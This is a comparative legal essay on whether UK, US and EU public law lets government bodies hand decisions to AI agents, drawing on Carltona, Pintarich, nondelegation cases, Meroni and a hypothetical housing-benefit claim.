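Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that one cannot assume an automated system may use a minister's power just because officials may do so under *Carltona*. Similarly, a statutory permission to delegate to a human does not necessarily allow delegation to software. Legislators often had not thought about automation, particularly in older statutes. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to use an automated system to make the decision. This may not be a significant issue if an official actively decides with AI as an aid. But if people only supervise the system and take no part in individual cases, the nature of the decision may have changed.

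Sales's lecture does not bind any court, but its caution fits the reasoning of *Adams*. If *Carltona* depends on what parliament intended for a particular power, a department has to show that parliament would have accepted software in the official's place. A department can easily show that parliament accepted officials acting for ministers, because parliament has always known that ministers rely on them.

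A defender of AI agents could reply that the reasons for *Carltona* apply equally to software. Ministers are as busy as they were in 1943, and they would answer to parliament for an agent as they do for an official. Software has no legal personality, but according to Romeo, officials have none separate from the minister either. If the law treats an official as an extension of the minister, it may seem odd to object to treating software the same way.

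The problem with this argument is that the official disappears only in legal theory. In an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025) explained that English public law developed without a concept of the state as a legal actor. Judges controlled individual administrators and expected them to explain their decisions. An official always made the decision attributed to the minister. She had read the file, could say why she refused the claim and might lose her job if she had behaved badly. Lord Greene could treat her decision as the minister's partly because there was such an official. Sales is fairly hopeful that the law can adapt, since it has already adapted to large bureaucracies, but he thinks the obstacles are greater this time.

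A more modest argument is that the alter ego is the official who approves the agent. Her choice of rules counts as the minister's, and the agent only applies those rules. This works for a benefit formula, much as it does for German traffic lights, but less well for discretionary decisions, because English law forbids an authority to "fetter" its discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it refuses to consider an unusual case. Sales suggested that a discretionary power may require oversight by the person who holds it, and that AI might have to be confined to aiding decisions, for instance by flagging cases for an official.

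His concern was partly that automated systems apply rigid criteria to every case, but an agent built on a language model can read and respond to an unexpected letter from a tenant. Such an agent may fetter discretion less than a tired official with a checklist does, but it is doubtful that the discretion it exercises is the minister's.

One academic proposal would use *Carltona*'s limits to regulate machine-learning systems. Courts would treat handing a decision to an algorithm as devolving it, and ask whether the law allows that devolution. This approach is attractive because a judge would not have to understand how the algorithm reached its answer, which even its designers may be unable to do. After *Adams*, the judge would look mainly at the statute's wording and the gravity of the power, and perhaps at whether the workload was too great for the office-holder.

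These limits would protect people well against automated detention but would probably do less for benefit claimants. Courts rarely see a single benefit decision as momentous, and the workload argument is strongest where there are millions of claims. An unreliable agent could therefore pass the test simply because its decisions were small and numerous. The proposal would also have the uncertainty that Illingworth criticised.

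### Statutes that let a computer decide

Parliament can settle the matter in advance with a deeming clause, a statutory provision that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958, for example, allows the minister to arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions that the minister may or must make. The law then treats those decisions as the minister's own.

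Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 achieves a similar result in a slightly different way. When certain social security statutes require a decision from the Secretary of State, an officer acting under his authority may make it, and so may a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible. In effect, Parliament has added the computer to those who can act for the minister under *Carltona*.

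Both sections provide authorisation that voters can trace back to their parliament, but they guarantee little control. The British officer need only be responsible for the computer's operation. That could describe someone who keeps the system running but does not know how it weighs illness against debt. This hardly mattered in 1998, because the computers mostly did arithmetic. The Australian condition sounds stricter. A court could hold that an agent is not under the minister's control if the department cannot reliably direct its choices, but it might equally decide that being able to switch the agent off is enough.

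### Whether a decision needs a mind

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows why deeming clauses can matter to citizens as well as to the government. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). In December 2014 the office sent him a letter that an official had generated from a computer template. The letter offered to accept a lump sum if he paid by the end of January. He paid, and the office then told him he still owed interest.

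Two of the three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum as full settlement of both the tax and the interest. But they held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, as AUSPUBLAW explains in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). A decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and they found that none had taken place.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that a mental process usually precedes a decision, but doubted that the law should require one in every context, including "intelligent" automated systems. He observed that people had once found it inconceivable that a complex decision could be made without one, but that this was changing. He also thought that an authority should not be able to disown what it had issued in the form of a decision. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because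 it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

Sceptics about AI agents can cite the majority's view, under which a system without a mind could not make a legal decision unless a statute said otherwise. But in this case the rule benefited the state and harmed a citizen who had relied on an official letter. On this reasoning, an authority that automates its correspondence could send out promises that it need not keep. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision". Kerr's approach is fairer to someone who receives such a letter, although it does not settle who should explain a decision that nobody thought about.

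A deeming clause solves the problem in *Pintarich* for the decisions it covers. This is a substantial gain, because the claimant has a decision to challenge and the minister cannot disown it on the ground that no official formed a view. *Carltona* also rests on a fiction, so the fiction in a deeming clause is not a reason to dismiss it.

A deeming clause settles only whose decision it is. It does not ensure that anyone in the department understands the decision, can explain it to parliament or will notice if the same error recurs thousands of times. Ministers remained formally responsible throughout Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme. If officials have set and tested the rule that a program applies, deeming preserves real responsibility, because someone can explain the rule and change it. If an agent makes discretionary choices that no official has considered, the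 responsibility is mostly formal, unless the statute also requires people to inspect and correct the agent's work. Australia's Migration Act partly provides for this by letting the minister replace certain computer-made decisions with more favourable ones.

In September 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales announced a project on automated decision-making in the public sector as part of its Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform. New Zealand's Law Commission has its own review of the subject. Sales expects British courts to adapt existing principles case by case unless parliament passes specific legislation.

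### When an official relies on an agent

Most current uses avoid the alter-ego problem because an official still makes the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides specific safeguards for solely automated decisions, but these do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that a public authority's older duty to take reasonable steps to inform itself before deciding can help fill this gap. The authority remains legally responsible for the decision.

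The duty comes from *Tameside*, a 1970s case in which the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not established whether it could do so without their help, and Lord Diplock considered that he had not adequately informed himself. Huq would apply the same reasoning to AI, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should know the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable.

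A court will enforce the duty only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, since information about a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once the authority depends on that system. Courts attach more importance to relevant information when an authority has wide discretion, which would make the duty more demanding for hardship claims than for arithmetic. The duty also strengthens ministerial responsibility, because a minister could hardly tell parliament that a faulty agent was to blame if a court had found that her department never tested it.

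### The housing-benefit claim under Westminster rules

In Britain the tenant's case depends first on who runs the scheme. Local councils administer housing benefit, whereas *Carltona* concerns ministers and their departments. Councils in England and Wales rely mainly on a statutory power to delegate to committees, their own officers or other councils. On Sales's reasoning, that power cannot be assumed to cover an AI agent. Section 2 would not help either, because it applies to decisions of the Secretary of State. The agent that refuses the tenant would therefore need another legal basis.

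Suppose instead that a national department pays the benefit and that section 2 covers the scheme. The refusal under the formula looks lawful if the facts are right, because Parliament has allowed a computer to decide, an officer is responsible for its operation, and a tribunal can redo the calculation. Unlike Germany's section 35a, section 2 does not exclude discretionary decisions.

The repayment order also seems to have a legal basis, but *Pintarich* suggests a complication. To settle the case quickly, the agent might tell the tenant that the department will accept half the money if she pays within a month, and she might borrow that sum and pay it. If a British court followed the Australian majority and no deeming clause applied, the department could argue that nobody had decided to waive the rest. Section 2 would weaken that argument considerably if the waiver was a decision within its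 scope. Otherwise, the department should either prevent the agent from making such offers or be prepared to honour them.

The hardship supplement is the most difficult part. Section 2 may permit a computer to decide it, but it does not expressly relax the rule against fettering discretion, so the tenant could argue that someone must be able to consider what is unusual about her case. Sales thought that human "safety-valves" may be particularly important in welfare and social housing, where people's livelihoods are at stake. The agent could probably produce plausible reasons for the refusal if a court asked for them. But courts are wary of reasons given only after the decision, and Sales said they should examine such reasons with particular care when the accountable official cannot explain the result herself.

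The tenant's member of parliament could also ask the minister about the refusal. The minister could describe the agent's instructions, publish its error rate and order an official to review the claim. That would be an adequate answer about the formula. But she could not say why her department had found the tenant's hardship insufficient for the supplement, because nobody there had considered it before the question arrived.

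## United States: limits on delegating power

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, who are elected separately, and courts have built their rules on delegation around that division. Lawyers use "nondelegation" loosely for the limits on giving away lawmaking or other governmental power, and they often conflate three doctrines. The first restricts what Congress may leave to agencies, the second what agencies may hand to outsiders, and the third what any part of the federal government may give to private bodies. It is not obvious which, if any, applies to an AI agent.

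### What Congress may leave to an agency

Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may let an agency use discretion in carrying out a statute if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928. A statute passes if Congress made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

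The intelligible principle test is easy to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes, for example, that the Supreme Court upheld a law that let an official set "fair and equitable" prices. The Court has struck down statutes for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935.

*What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, points out that Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's action will affect the whole national economy than when the agency is defining a "country elevator" for grain. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also presume that Congress has not left decisions of great political and economic significance to the executive unless it clearly says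 so.

These limits have little to do with who or what does the work inside the agency. A benefit statute with a clear formula still provides an intelligible principle after the agency replaces its caseworkers with software.

### Passing a power outside the agency

Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the big telephone companies' local networks their rivals could lease. The FCC left some of these decisions to state regulators. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency could not pass these decisions on.

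The court presumed that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise. But an agency may subdelegate to outsiders, even public bodies like those in this case, only with positive evidence that Congress allowed it. The court reasoned that when outsiders decide, people find it harder to tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsiders may pursue aims that differ from the agency's, a risk it called "policy drift". An agency may still ask outsiders for facts and advice, as long as it makes the final decision itself.

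This is a presumption about what Congress intended, so Congress can override it by statute.

### Power in private hands

Congress has less freedom to delegate power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of the people they regulated.

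Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function[ed] subordinately" to the commission, which had authority over them and monitored their work.

The two coal cases still define the limits of the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government may get help from private actors but may not give them unsupervised governmental authority.

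### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al.* (2025) is the leading modern case on both delegation by Congress and delegation to private parties. The case concerned a 1996 statute that requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Each quarter the FCC sets the percentage of revenue that carriers must pay by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue. If projected expenses were $2 billion and projected revenue were $8 billion, the rate would be 25%, and a carrier with projected revenue of $100 million would owe $25 million.

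A private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares these projections. Consumers' Research, a campaigning non-profit, challenged the 25.2% rate for early 2022. It argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had let the company exercise that power. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the two delegations together were unconstitutional, without deciding whether either was on its own. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

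Writing for the Court, Justice Kagan found an intelligible principle in the requirement that contributions be "sufficient". The FCC must raise as much as its programmes need and no more, and the statute limits whom they may serve and which services they may fund.

She also found that the FCC had kept control of the company. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, and it has to ask the FCC whenever the rules are unclear or do not cover a situation. Anyone who objects to what the company does can have the FCC consider the matter from scratch. The company adds up the carriers' revenue figures and estimates expenses under detailed FCC rules, and the FCC reviews the results before it sets the rate.

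Consumers' Research replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. Kagan thought it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret, since the company might have settled disagreements with the FCC informally beforehand, or its task might be so narrow that there was little to disagree about.

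An agency that uses AI agents could rely heavily on this passage. If an agent only applies a formula, officials should rarely need to correct it, and a 99% approval rate may simply mean the software works. The same rate could result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Court's test does not distinguish these cases, because it depends only on whether the agency's approval was necessary.

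The opinion is less helpful to an agency that wants to treat silence as approval. Under the FCC's rules, the published rate is "deemed approved" after 14 days, and Consumers' Research argued that this let the company's projections take effect by default. Kagan rejected the argument because the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the rate before the 14 days began. That period only gave it a last chance to change its mind. An agency that let an AI agent's refusals stand unless an official objected within two weeks could not show that anyone had made a decision before the two weeks began, so the case would give it much less support.

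### The dissent and the state of the doctrine

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, he regarded the contributions as a tax and argued that the Court had never let an agency tax people domestically unless Congress had prescribed the rate. He thought "universal service" was too vague and changeable to limit the tax as a numerical cap would. He also criticized the Court for being "feeble" about delegation while vigorously enforcing the separation of powers elsewhere.

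Gorsuch objects to unelected officials making what amounts to law. His objection would apply to a vague statute whether people or software carried it out, though it might seem more pressing with software. But the Court does not seem eager to adopt a stricter test. In June 2026 it declined to hear a case about refrigerant gases that would have let it change or replace the intelligible-principle test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

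The private nondelegation doctrine may be less secure. Justice Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the doctrine exists independently, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text that generally bars private delegations. The Court has never formally recognised the doctrine, according to Notice & Comment.

### The horse-racing cases

Three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider several cases about horse racing in light of that decision. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, oversees the Authority.

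The Fifth Circuit first struck down the corporation's rule-making power because the FTC could not reject a rule merely for being bad policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC said it had no power to question the corporation's view. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to or change the rules, which satisfied the Fifth Circuit. The remaining dispute is about enforcement. The corporation does not need the FTC's prior approval to investigate people, search their premises, fine them or sue them. Anyone fined can have an FTC judge, and possibly the FTC itself, consider the fine afresh.

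Courts disagree about whether such later review is enough. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law unanimously in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that the court considered the corporation subordinate because it lacks the final say over rules or enforcement. The court also reasoned that the FTC could use its rule-making power to tighten its control over the corporation, for instance by requiring permission before it acted against anyone.

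In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that a private body is not subordinate to an agency if it can fine people without the agency's approval. A penalty takes effect at once unless someone suspends it, and many people may settle before the FTC reviews the case. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police reviewed every fine, everyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

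The federal government disagrees. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, its lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The corporation finds the violation by watching a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. They argued that the corporation has therefore, in practice, only made a recommendation.

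This works well for someone who asks for a review, but perhaps few people do. In 2024 Texas told the Supreme Court that the corporation had issued more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken over 375 actions on doping and medication, as SCOTUSblog reported. The FTC's website showed that an agency judge had reviewed sanctions in just 13 cases. Kagan's point that a low rejection rate is ambiguous does not help here, because the agency never had to approve or reject the outcome in nearly all these cases.

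In September 2026, petitions from both sides were pending before the Supreme Court. The government wanted the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision and hold the Sixth Circuit case in the meantime.

### Where an AI agent fits

An AI agent is neither an agency nor a private person, although the company that developed it is usually private. How the limits on delegation apply depends largely on who runs the agent and who makes the choices that determine its answers.

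If an agency runs the agent on its own systems under its own instructions, the agent looks most like a subordinate, and the court in *U.S. Telecom* presumed that an agency may subdelegate to subordinates. But the court had in mind people who work for the agency, and some statutes expressly refer to such people. The Social Security statute, for example, lets the head of the agency delegate decisions to its "officers and employees", and software is neither. If a contractor runs the agent as a service and can change it without asking the agency, the agent looks more like an outsider. Policy drift then becomes a concrete worry, because a model update could make decisions stricter although nobody at the agency wanted that.

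*Carter Coal* applies less directly. Unlike the coal producers in that case, an agent has no business of its own, and it would not obviously gain from refusing a tenant. Its developer does have interests, such as renewing the contract or earning a fee for each closed case. But the developer usually does not decide the claim, just as the manufacturer of a breath-testing device does not decide who is drunk. The private nondelegation doctrine becomes relevant if the developer keeps enough control to influence how the agency treats people.

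Courts sometimes have to decide whether a nominally private body is really part of the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court found in 2015 that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was governmental because the elected branches had created it, controlled its board, defined its mission and supervised its budget. An AI agent closely controlled by a government agency would do well on most of these criteria, but the test is for organisations, and applying it to software would be a stretch. The Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs who may hold significant federal office, raises a separate difficulty.

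### Is the algorithm only a tool?

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lehr avoided much of this classification problem in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), an influential article on machine learning in federal agencies. They argued that an algorithm is best seen as a tool the agency uses within its own power, much like a measuring instrument, so the agency delegates nothing when it relies on the result.

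They also had a fallback argument in case a court did see a delegation. People must give a machine-learning system a mathematical objective, such as minimising the number of wrong predictions. Such an objective is more precise than most phrases that courts have accepted as intelligible principles. An algorithm also has none of the business interests that made the coal producers' power so objectionable.

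This is a strong argument for the systems that agencies used in 2017, but an objective can be precise without being neutral. Suppose an agency tests two versions of a benefit system on 1,000 claims. One wrongly pays 40 people and refuses 10, while the other wrongly pays 10 and refuses 40. Both make 50 mistakes, so an instruction to minimise mistakes does not distinguish between them. Deciding how much worse it is to refuse a tenant who is entitled to help than to pay one who isn't is a policy decision. Choosing the data can also be a policy decision, because a system that learns from a harsh office's past decisions will tend to reproduce its harshness.

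Coglianese and Lehr can accept this and say that the agency's officials make these choices, so the policy remains the agency's. That answer is convincing if officials make the choices knowingly and can explain them. It fails if the developer sets the balance between the two kinds of error and the agency never asks about it.

The answer is also harder to sustain for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent gets its task from a prompt, written in ordinary language, in which an agency might tell it to "settle claims fairly and promptly". The model's training has a mathematical objective, but one unrelated to housing benefit. How the agent weighs debt against illness depends partly on the prompt and partly on training the developer did for other purposes. Engel's tests of moral instructions suggest that the prompt may not always override that training. So the comparison with a measuring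 instrument fits the formula well but the hardship supplement rather poorly.

### Treating the AI as the agency

Administrative law has long dealt with decision-makers who know more than those who oversee them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to ask when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. In his comparison, the AI system takes the place of the agency, and humans take the place of Congress and the courts.

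Agencies have more expertise than legislators but may drift from the purposes legislators gave them. Congress and the courts cannot check every technical judgement, so they rely on other controls. Caputo suggests borrowing several of these for AI. Under this proposal, people would delegate specific tasks with clear guidance and keep some matters for humans, possibly including critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. AI systems would have to give reasons, follow set procedures and respond to public comments.

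For example, an AI system might research and propose a threshold for testing dangerous models, which an accountable person might then accept or reject. Caputo is more willing to let AI decide where a company should concentrate its safety testing, provided the decisions are explained and humans approve large changes.

Courts require an agency to give its actual reasons for a decision, not a plausible justification invented afterwards. Caputo thinks that examining a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning might eventually give courts better assurance that the stated reasons are the real ones than they get from human agencies. This is possible, but a language model's fluent explanation is not yet good evidence of why it gave a particular answer.

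Caputo presents his analysis as preliminary, and the analogy has an important gap. The agencies in his comparison have human leaders whom Congress can question and whom, in many cases, the president can dismiss. In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh described delegations to executive agencies as in effect delegations to the president, because the president controls and directs their officials. Good procedures would not by themselves put an AI system under an elected president's control. An agency would still have to assign the system to someone who directs it and whom the president can direct.

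### The housing-benefit claim under US law

These doctrines limit the federal government, but local housing agencies run the main American rent subsidy. So suppose instead that a federal agency pays the tenant's benefit and uses an AI agent that a private company developed.

Courts would almost certainly uphold the statute itself, because a benefit formula is far more definite than a "fair and equitable" standard. They would probably also uphold a power to relieve hardship, since its purpose is clear and Congress has defined who can claim.

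If an official must approve each letter, the agent is giving advice, which both *U.S. Telecom* and *Consumers' Research* allow an agency to take from outsiders. An official might approve 300 letters in an afternoon, including refusals of the hardship supplement, without the agency unlawfully delegating its power. The German double-majority reasoning is stricter, because it would require the official's own judgement to decide the matter. The American rule also helps an agency that drafts regulations with AI, as the Department of Transportation has done, so long as an authorised official issues them.

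But Kagan's remark about approval addressed only the claim that the FCC had given its power to a private company. It did not establish that a hurried approval is a properly reasoned decision. The tenant could still argue that the agency gave no genuine reasons for refusing the supplement, or that it denied her the fair procedure the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires. These arguments would probably help her more than any nondelegation doctrine.

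If nobody approves the letter, collecting the tenant's records causes little difficulty, because even outsiders may gather facts for an agency. The agency could also defend the refusal based on the formula as the product of a tool.

Like the horse-racing fines, the repayment order takes effect before any official has seen it, and the agency reviews it only if the person ordered to repay objects. If a court attributed the agent's decisions to the private developer, the order would be unconstitutional under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning might allow it if the agency wrote the rules and would consider the case afresh. If the court treated the agent as the agency's own tool, the private nondelegation doctrine would not apply.

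The hardship refusal is the hardest to defend in that way, so under *U.S. Telecom* the agency might need to show that Congress had allowed something other than its staff to make the choice. Congress could give that permission with a clause like the British and Australian ones that let a computer decide. But the clause would not make the refusal lawful if a court found that the agent's discretion really belonged to a private company, because *Carter Coal* and the Fifth Circuit's horse-racing decisions all struck down powers that Congress had expressly granted.

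The Supreme Court has not said how it would classify an AI agent that makes such choices. An agency can largely avoid the question by having an official approve every letter. For nondelegation purposes, it makes little difference whether the official reads the file.

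## European Union: conferred powers and automated decisions

The European Union has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, a principle lawyers call conferral. Each EU institution may use only the powers that the treaties give it. Agencies are further from the voters and need a basis in legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers normally adopt together. The EU's executive therefore has few powers beyond those that legislation expressly confers on it, as the legal scholar Herwig Hofmann explains in *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), which he edited with Felix Pflücke. An EU agency that let an AI agent refuse claims would be passing on a power that legislation had given it for a defined purpose.

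EU law limits the transfer of public authority to AI agents in two ways. Its delegation rules protect the division of powers among the institutions, while its rules on good administration and data protection protect people subject to an authority's decisions. The two sets of rules developed separately, and a system can comply with one while breaking the other.

### *Meroni*

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, held down the price of scrap metal by making steelmakers pay into a common fund. Its executive, the High Authority, had two private-law companies in Brussels run the scheme. Two Italian steel firms, both called Meroni, failed to pay, and the High Authority issued enforceable orders against them. The firms complained that it had not explained how it calculated the sums. The High Authority replied that it had delegated the task and acted through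 the companies, according to Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*.

The Court of Justice annulled the orders in 1958. If the High Authority had run the fund itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish data, so it could not delegate the work without passing on those duties.

The Court then held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria set by the delegating authority. It ruled out delegating discretion wide enough to make economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace the delegator's and cause "an actual transfer of responsibility". The Court saw the balance of powers between the institutions as a guarantee for the firms subject to the treaty, and delegating wide discretion to outside bodies would have made that guarantee ineffective.

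Patrin's study of the case file shows that the Court raised this balance on its own initiative. The advocate general, who advises the Court, was mainly concerned with whether firms could still get proper judicial review, and would arguably have accepted the scheme if it had allowed this. So *Meroni* contains two separate ideas. A delegate must work under the same duties as the delegator, and some choices must stay with the body the treaty gave them to, however well the delegate explains its decisions.

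### How the Court relaxed the rule

After the financial crisis, EU legislation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom argued that the legislation gave ESMA very broad political discretion.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), relying on how closely the legislation had confined the power. ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities have done nothing or too little. It must consider whether its measure would really address the threat and whether it would create disproportionate uncertainty. It must also consult the EU's systemic-risk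 board, notify the national authorities and review the measure at least every three months.

*Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) notes that the Court thereby accepted some discretion where a task needs a high degree of professional expertise. It also mattered that the treaties now expressly provide for agencies' acts and let courts review them, which the coal and steel treaty had not done for the Brussels companies.

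A later dispute concerned the European Commission's approval of an agency decision. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sold Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme less than an hour later. The legislation, as reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse a scheme or object to its discretionary aspects. Shareholders and creditors said the Commission had rubber-stamped the agency's choice.

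The EU's General Court thought the procedure complied with *Meroni*. In its view, the Commission could make an informed judgement because it had taken part informally while the agency prepared its plan. The Commission could also refer to the agency's reasons without writing its own. One critic whom Simoncini cites objected that nobody can then tell whether the Commission used its discretion or merely validated someone else's.

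On appeal in 2024, the Court of Justice held that people must challenge the Commission's endorsement of the scheme, because the scheme's discretionary aspects were inseparable from its technical ones. This complicates any plan to give an AI agent the "technical" part of a decision and leave the value judgements to officials. If the agent chooses which evidence counts and how to weigh it, it may already have made part of the value judgement.

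But EU agencies do not always need another institution's approval. MLex's *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision* (2025) reported that the Court dismissed a failed Latvian bank's appeal in December 2025. According to the Single Resolution Board, the ruling confirmed that the Board does not need such approval to decide against rescuing or winding up a bank under the EU scheme, and that this power is compatible with *Meroni*.

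Simoncini argues that the Court should stop dividing tasks into political and technical ones, because complex technical assessments can require value judgements. In her view, an agency's discretion should be acceptable if the legislature has already settled the priorities. This seems a better test for AI agents too, because it depends on what the legislature decided rather than on how mathematical the work looks.

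### Can software be a delegate?

Read literally, *Meroni* does not apply to software. The Court was discussing powers entrusted to other bodies, and a program is not a body. It has no legal personality and nobody can sue it. An institution that uses software could say it has delegated nothing, much as Coglianese and Lehr said of American agencies.

Hofmann nonetheless uses delegation principles to test automated decisions, under the label "cyber delegation". One reason is that software can turn a general statute into answers for particular people, as administrative rules normally do. Another is that whoever delegates a task usually knows less about it than the delegate does, and with machine learning this gap may become so large that the delegating institution cannot meaningfully check the work.

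An outside body may also have built the software. The agency eu-LISA, which runs the EU's border databases, uses private contractors to build its biometric matching systems. According to research that Hofmann cites, the agency would not have access to the training data for one of these systems, so it could not check the data for bias. A court could apply *Meroni* to such a contractor without deciding whether software is a body. The contractor, like the Brussels companies, would be making choices that the public institution could not fully account for.

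As with German traffic lights, the literal reading is persuasive for a program that only carries out rules written by the institution's officials, because it doesn't replace any of their choices. The objection in *Meroni* becomes relevant once the agent, or the company that trained it, supplies criteria the institution never chose.

If a court applied *Meroni* to an AI agent, it would probably begin with the legislation. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a policy for legislation, even when the legislature lets the Commission fill in the rest. Hofmann thinks this standard should also govern automated systems. Under that standard, the legislature could not leave an AI tool to balance basic values, either openly or by saying nothing.

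The ESMA judgment suggests how detailed the conditions might have to be. If an EU agency wanted its AI agent to suspend grants, the legislation might allow a suspension only if two official records conflict and the recipient has not explained the conflict within 30 days. The agent might have to notify a named official, and the suspension might lapse after three months unless the official renewed it. A court could test the agent's decision against these limits, which it could hardly do if the agent's only instruction were to "protect the fund from misuse".

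The delegating institution would also have to supervise the agent continuously, as the Court has already required in surveillance cases. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it said authorities must regularly re-examine the criteria and databases behind an automated analysis to make sure they are reliable and up to date. As in Germany, a new model from the supplier would presumably require a new check.

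These requirements matter more because, as Hofmann points out, computer code is not an act of an EU institution, so nobody can challenge it in the EU courts, either directly or indirectly in another case. A claimant can challenge only the decision she received. If the legislation does not specify the criteria, the court has no standard by which to find that decision wrong.

It is less clear how much discretion *Meroni* would leave to an AI agent. Simoncini reports that in the Banco Popular appeal the Court associated broad discretion with the fundamental issues of a policy area, where the decision-maker must balance conflicting objectives. Refusing one hardship claim hardly sets economic policy, but a single agent deciding 50,000 claims applies the same leanings to all of them, whereas the different views of a hundred caseworkers would partly cancel out. The agent's leanings could change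 who gets the money as much as an amendment to the regulation would, and I expect a court that took *Meroni* seriously would look at the combined effect of its decisions.

EU law has no general rule permitting automation that would settle these points. It does not even define an automated administrative decision, as Marchetti notes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. *European Union* (2026), from the same comparative study, treats the AI Act as the legal basis for EU bodies' use of AI, but accepts that the Act is not a framework for automated administrative decisions. That basis looks weak for binding decisions, because rules on using a tool safely do not show that the legislature wanted the tool to decide who gets a grant.

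### Reasons and good administration

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. Those bodies must hear a person before taking a measure against them, give them access to their file and give reasons for decisions. The article binds only EU bodies, but the Court applies much the same rights to national authorities as general principles of EU law.

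AI can help an authority respect some of these rights. In *Künstliche Intelligenz kommt, das öffentliche Recht bleibt*, Galetta and Hofmann (2024) quote an advocate general's remark that slow administration is bad administration, and suggest that EU constitutional law might sometimes even require authorities to automate.

Giving reasons for an automated decision is harder. Some developers propose a second AI system that takes the first one's answer and constructs a plausible justification for it. Galetta and Hofmann object that this justification may differ from the considerations that produced the answer. They would require the authority to disclose that it used automation, name the system and its databases, and document which information it used and how that information relates to the result. A claimant could then at least discover that the agent had relied on an old payslip, even if nobody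 could fully explain the model.

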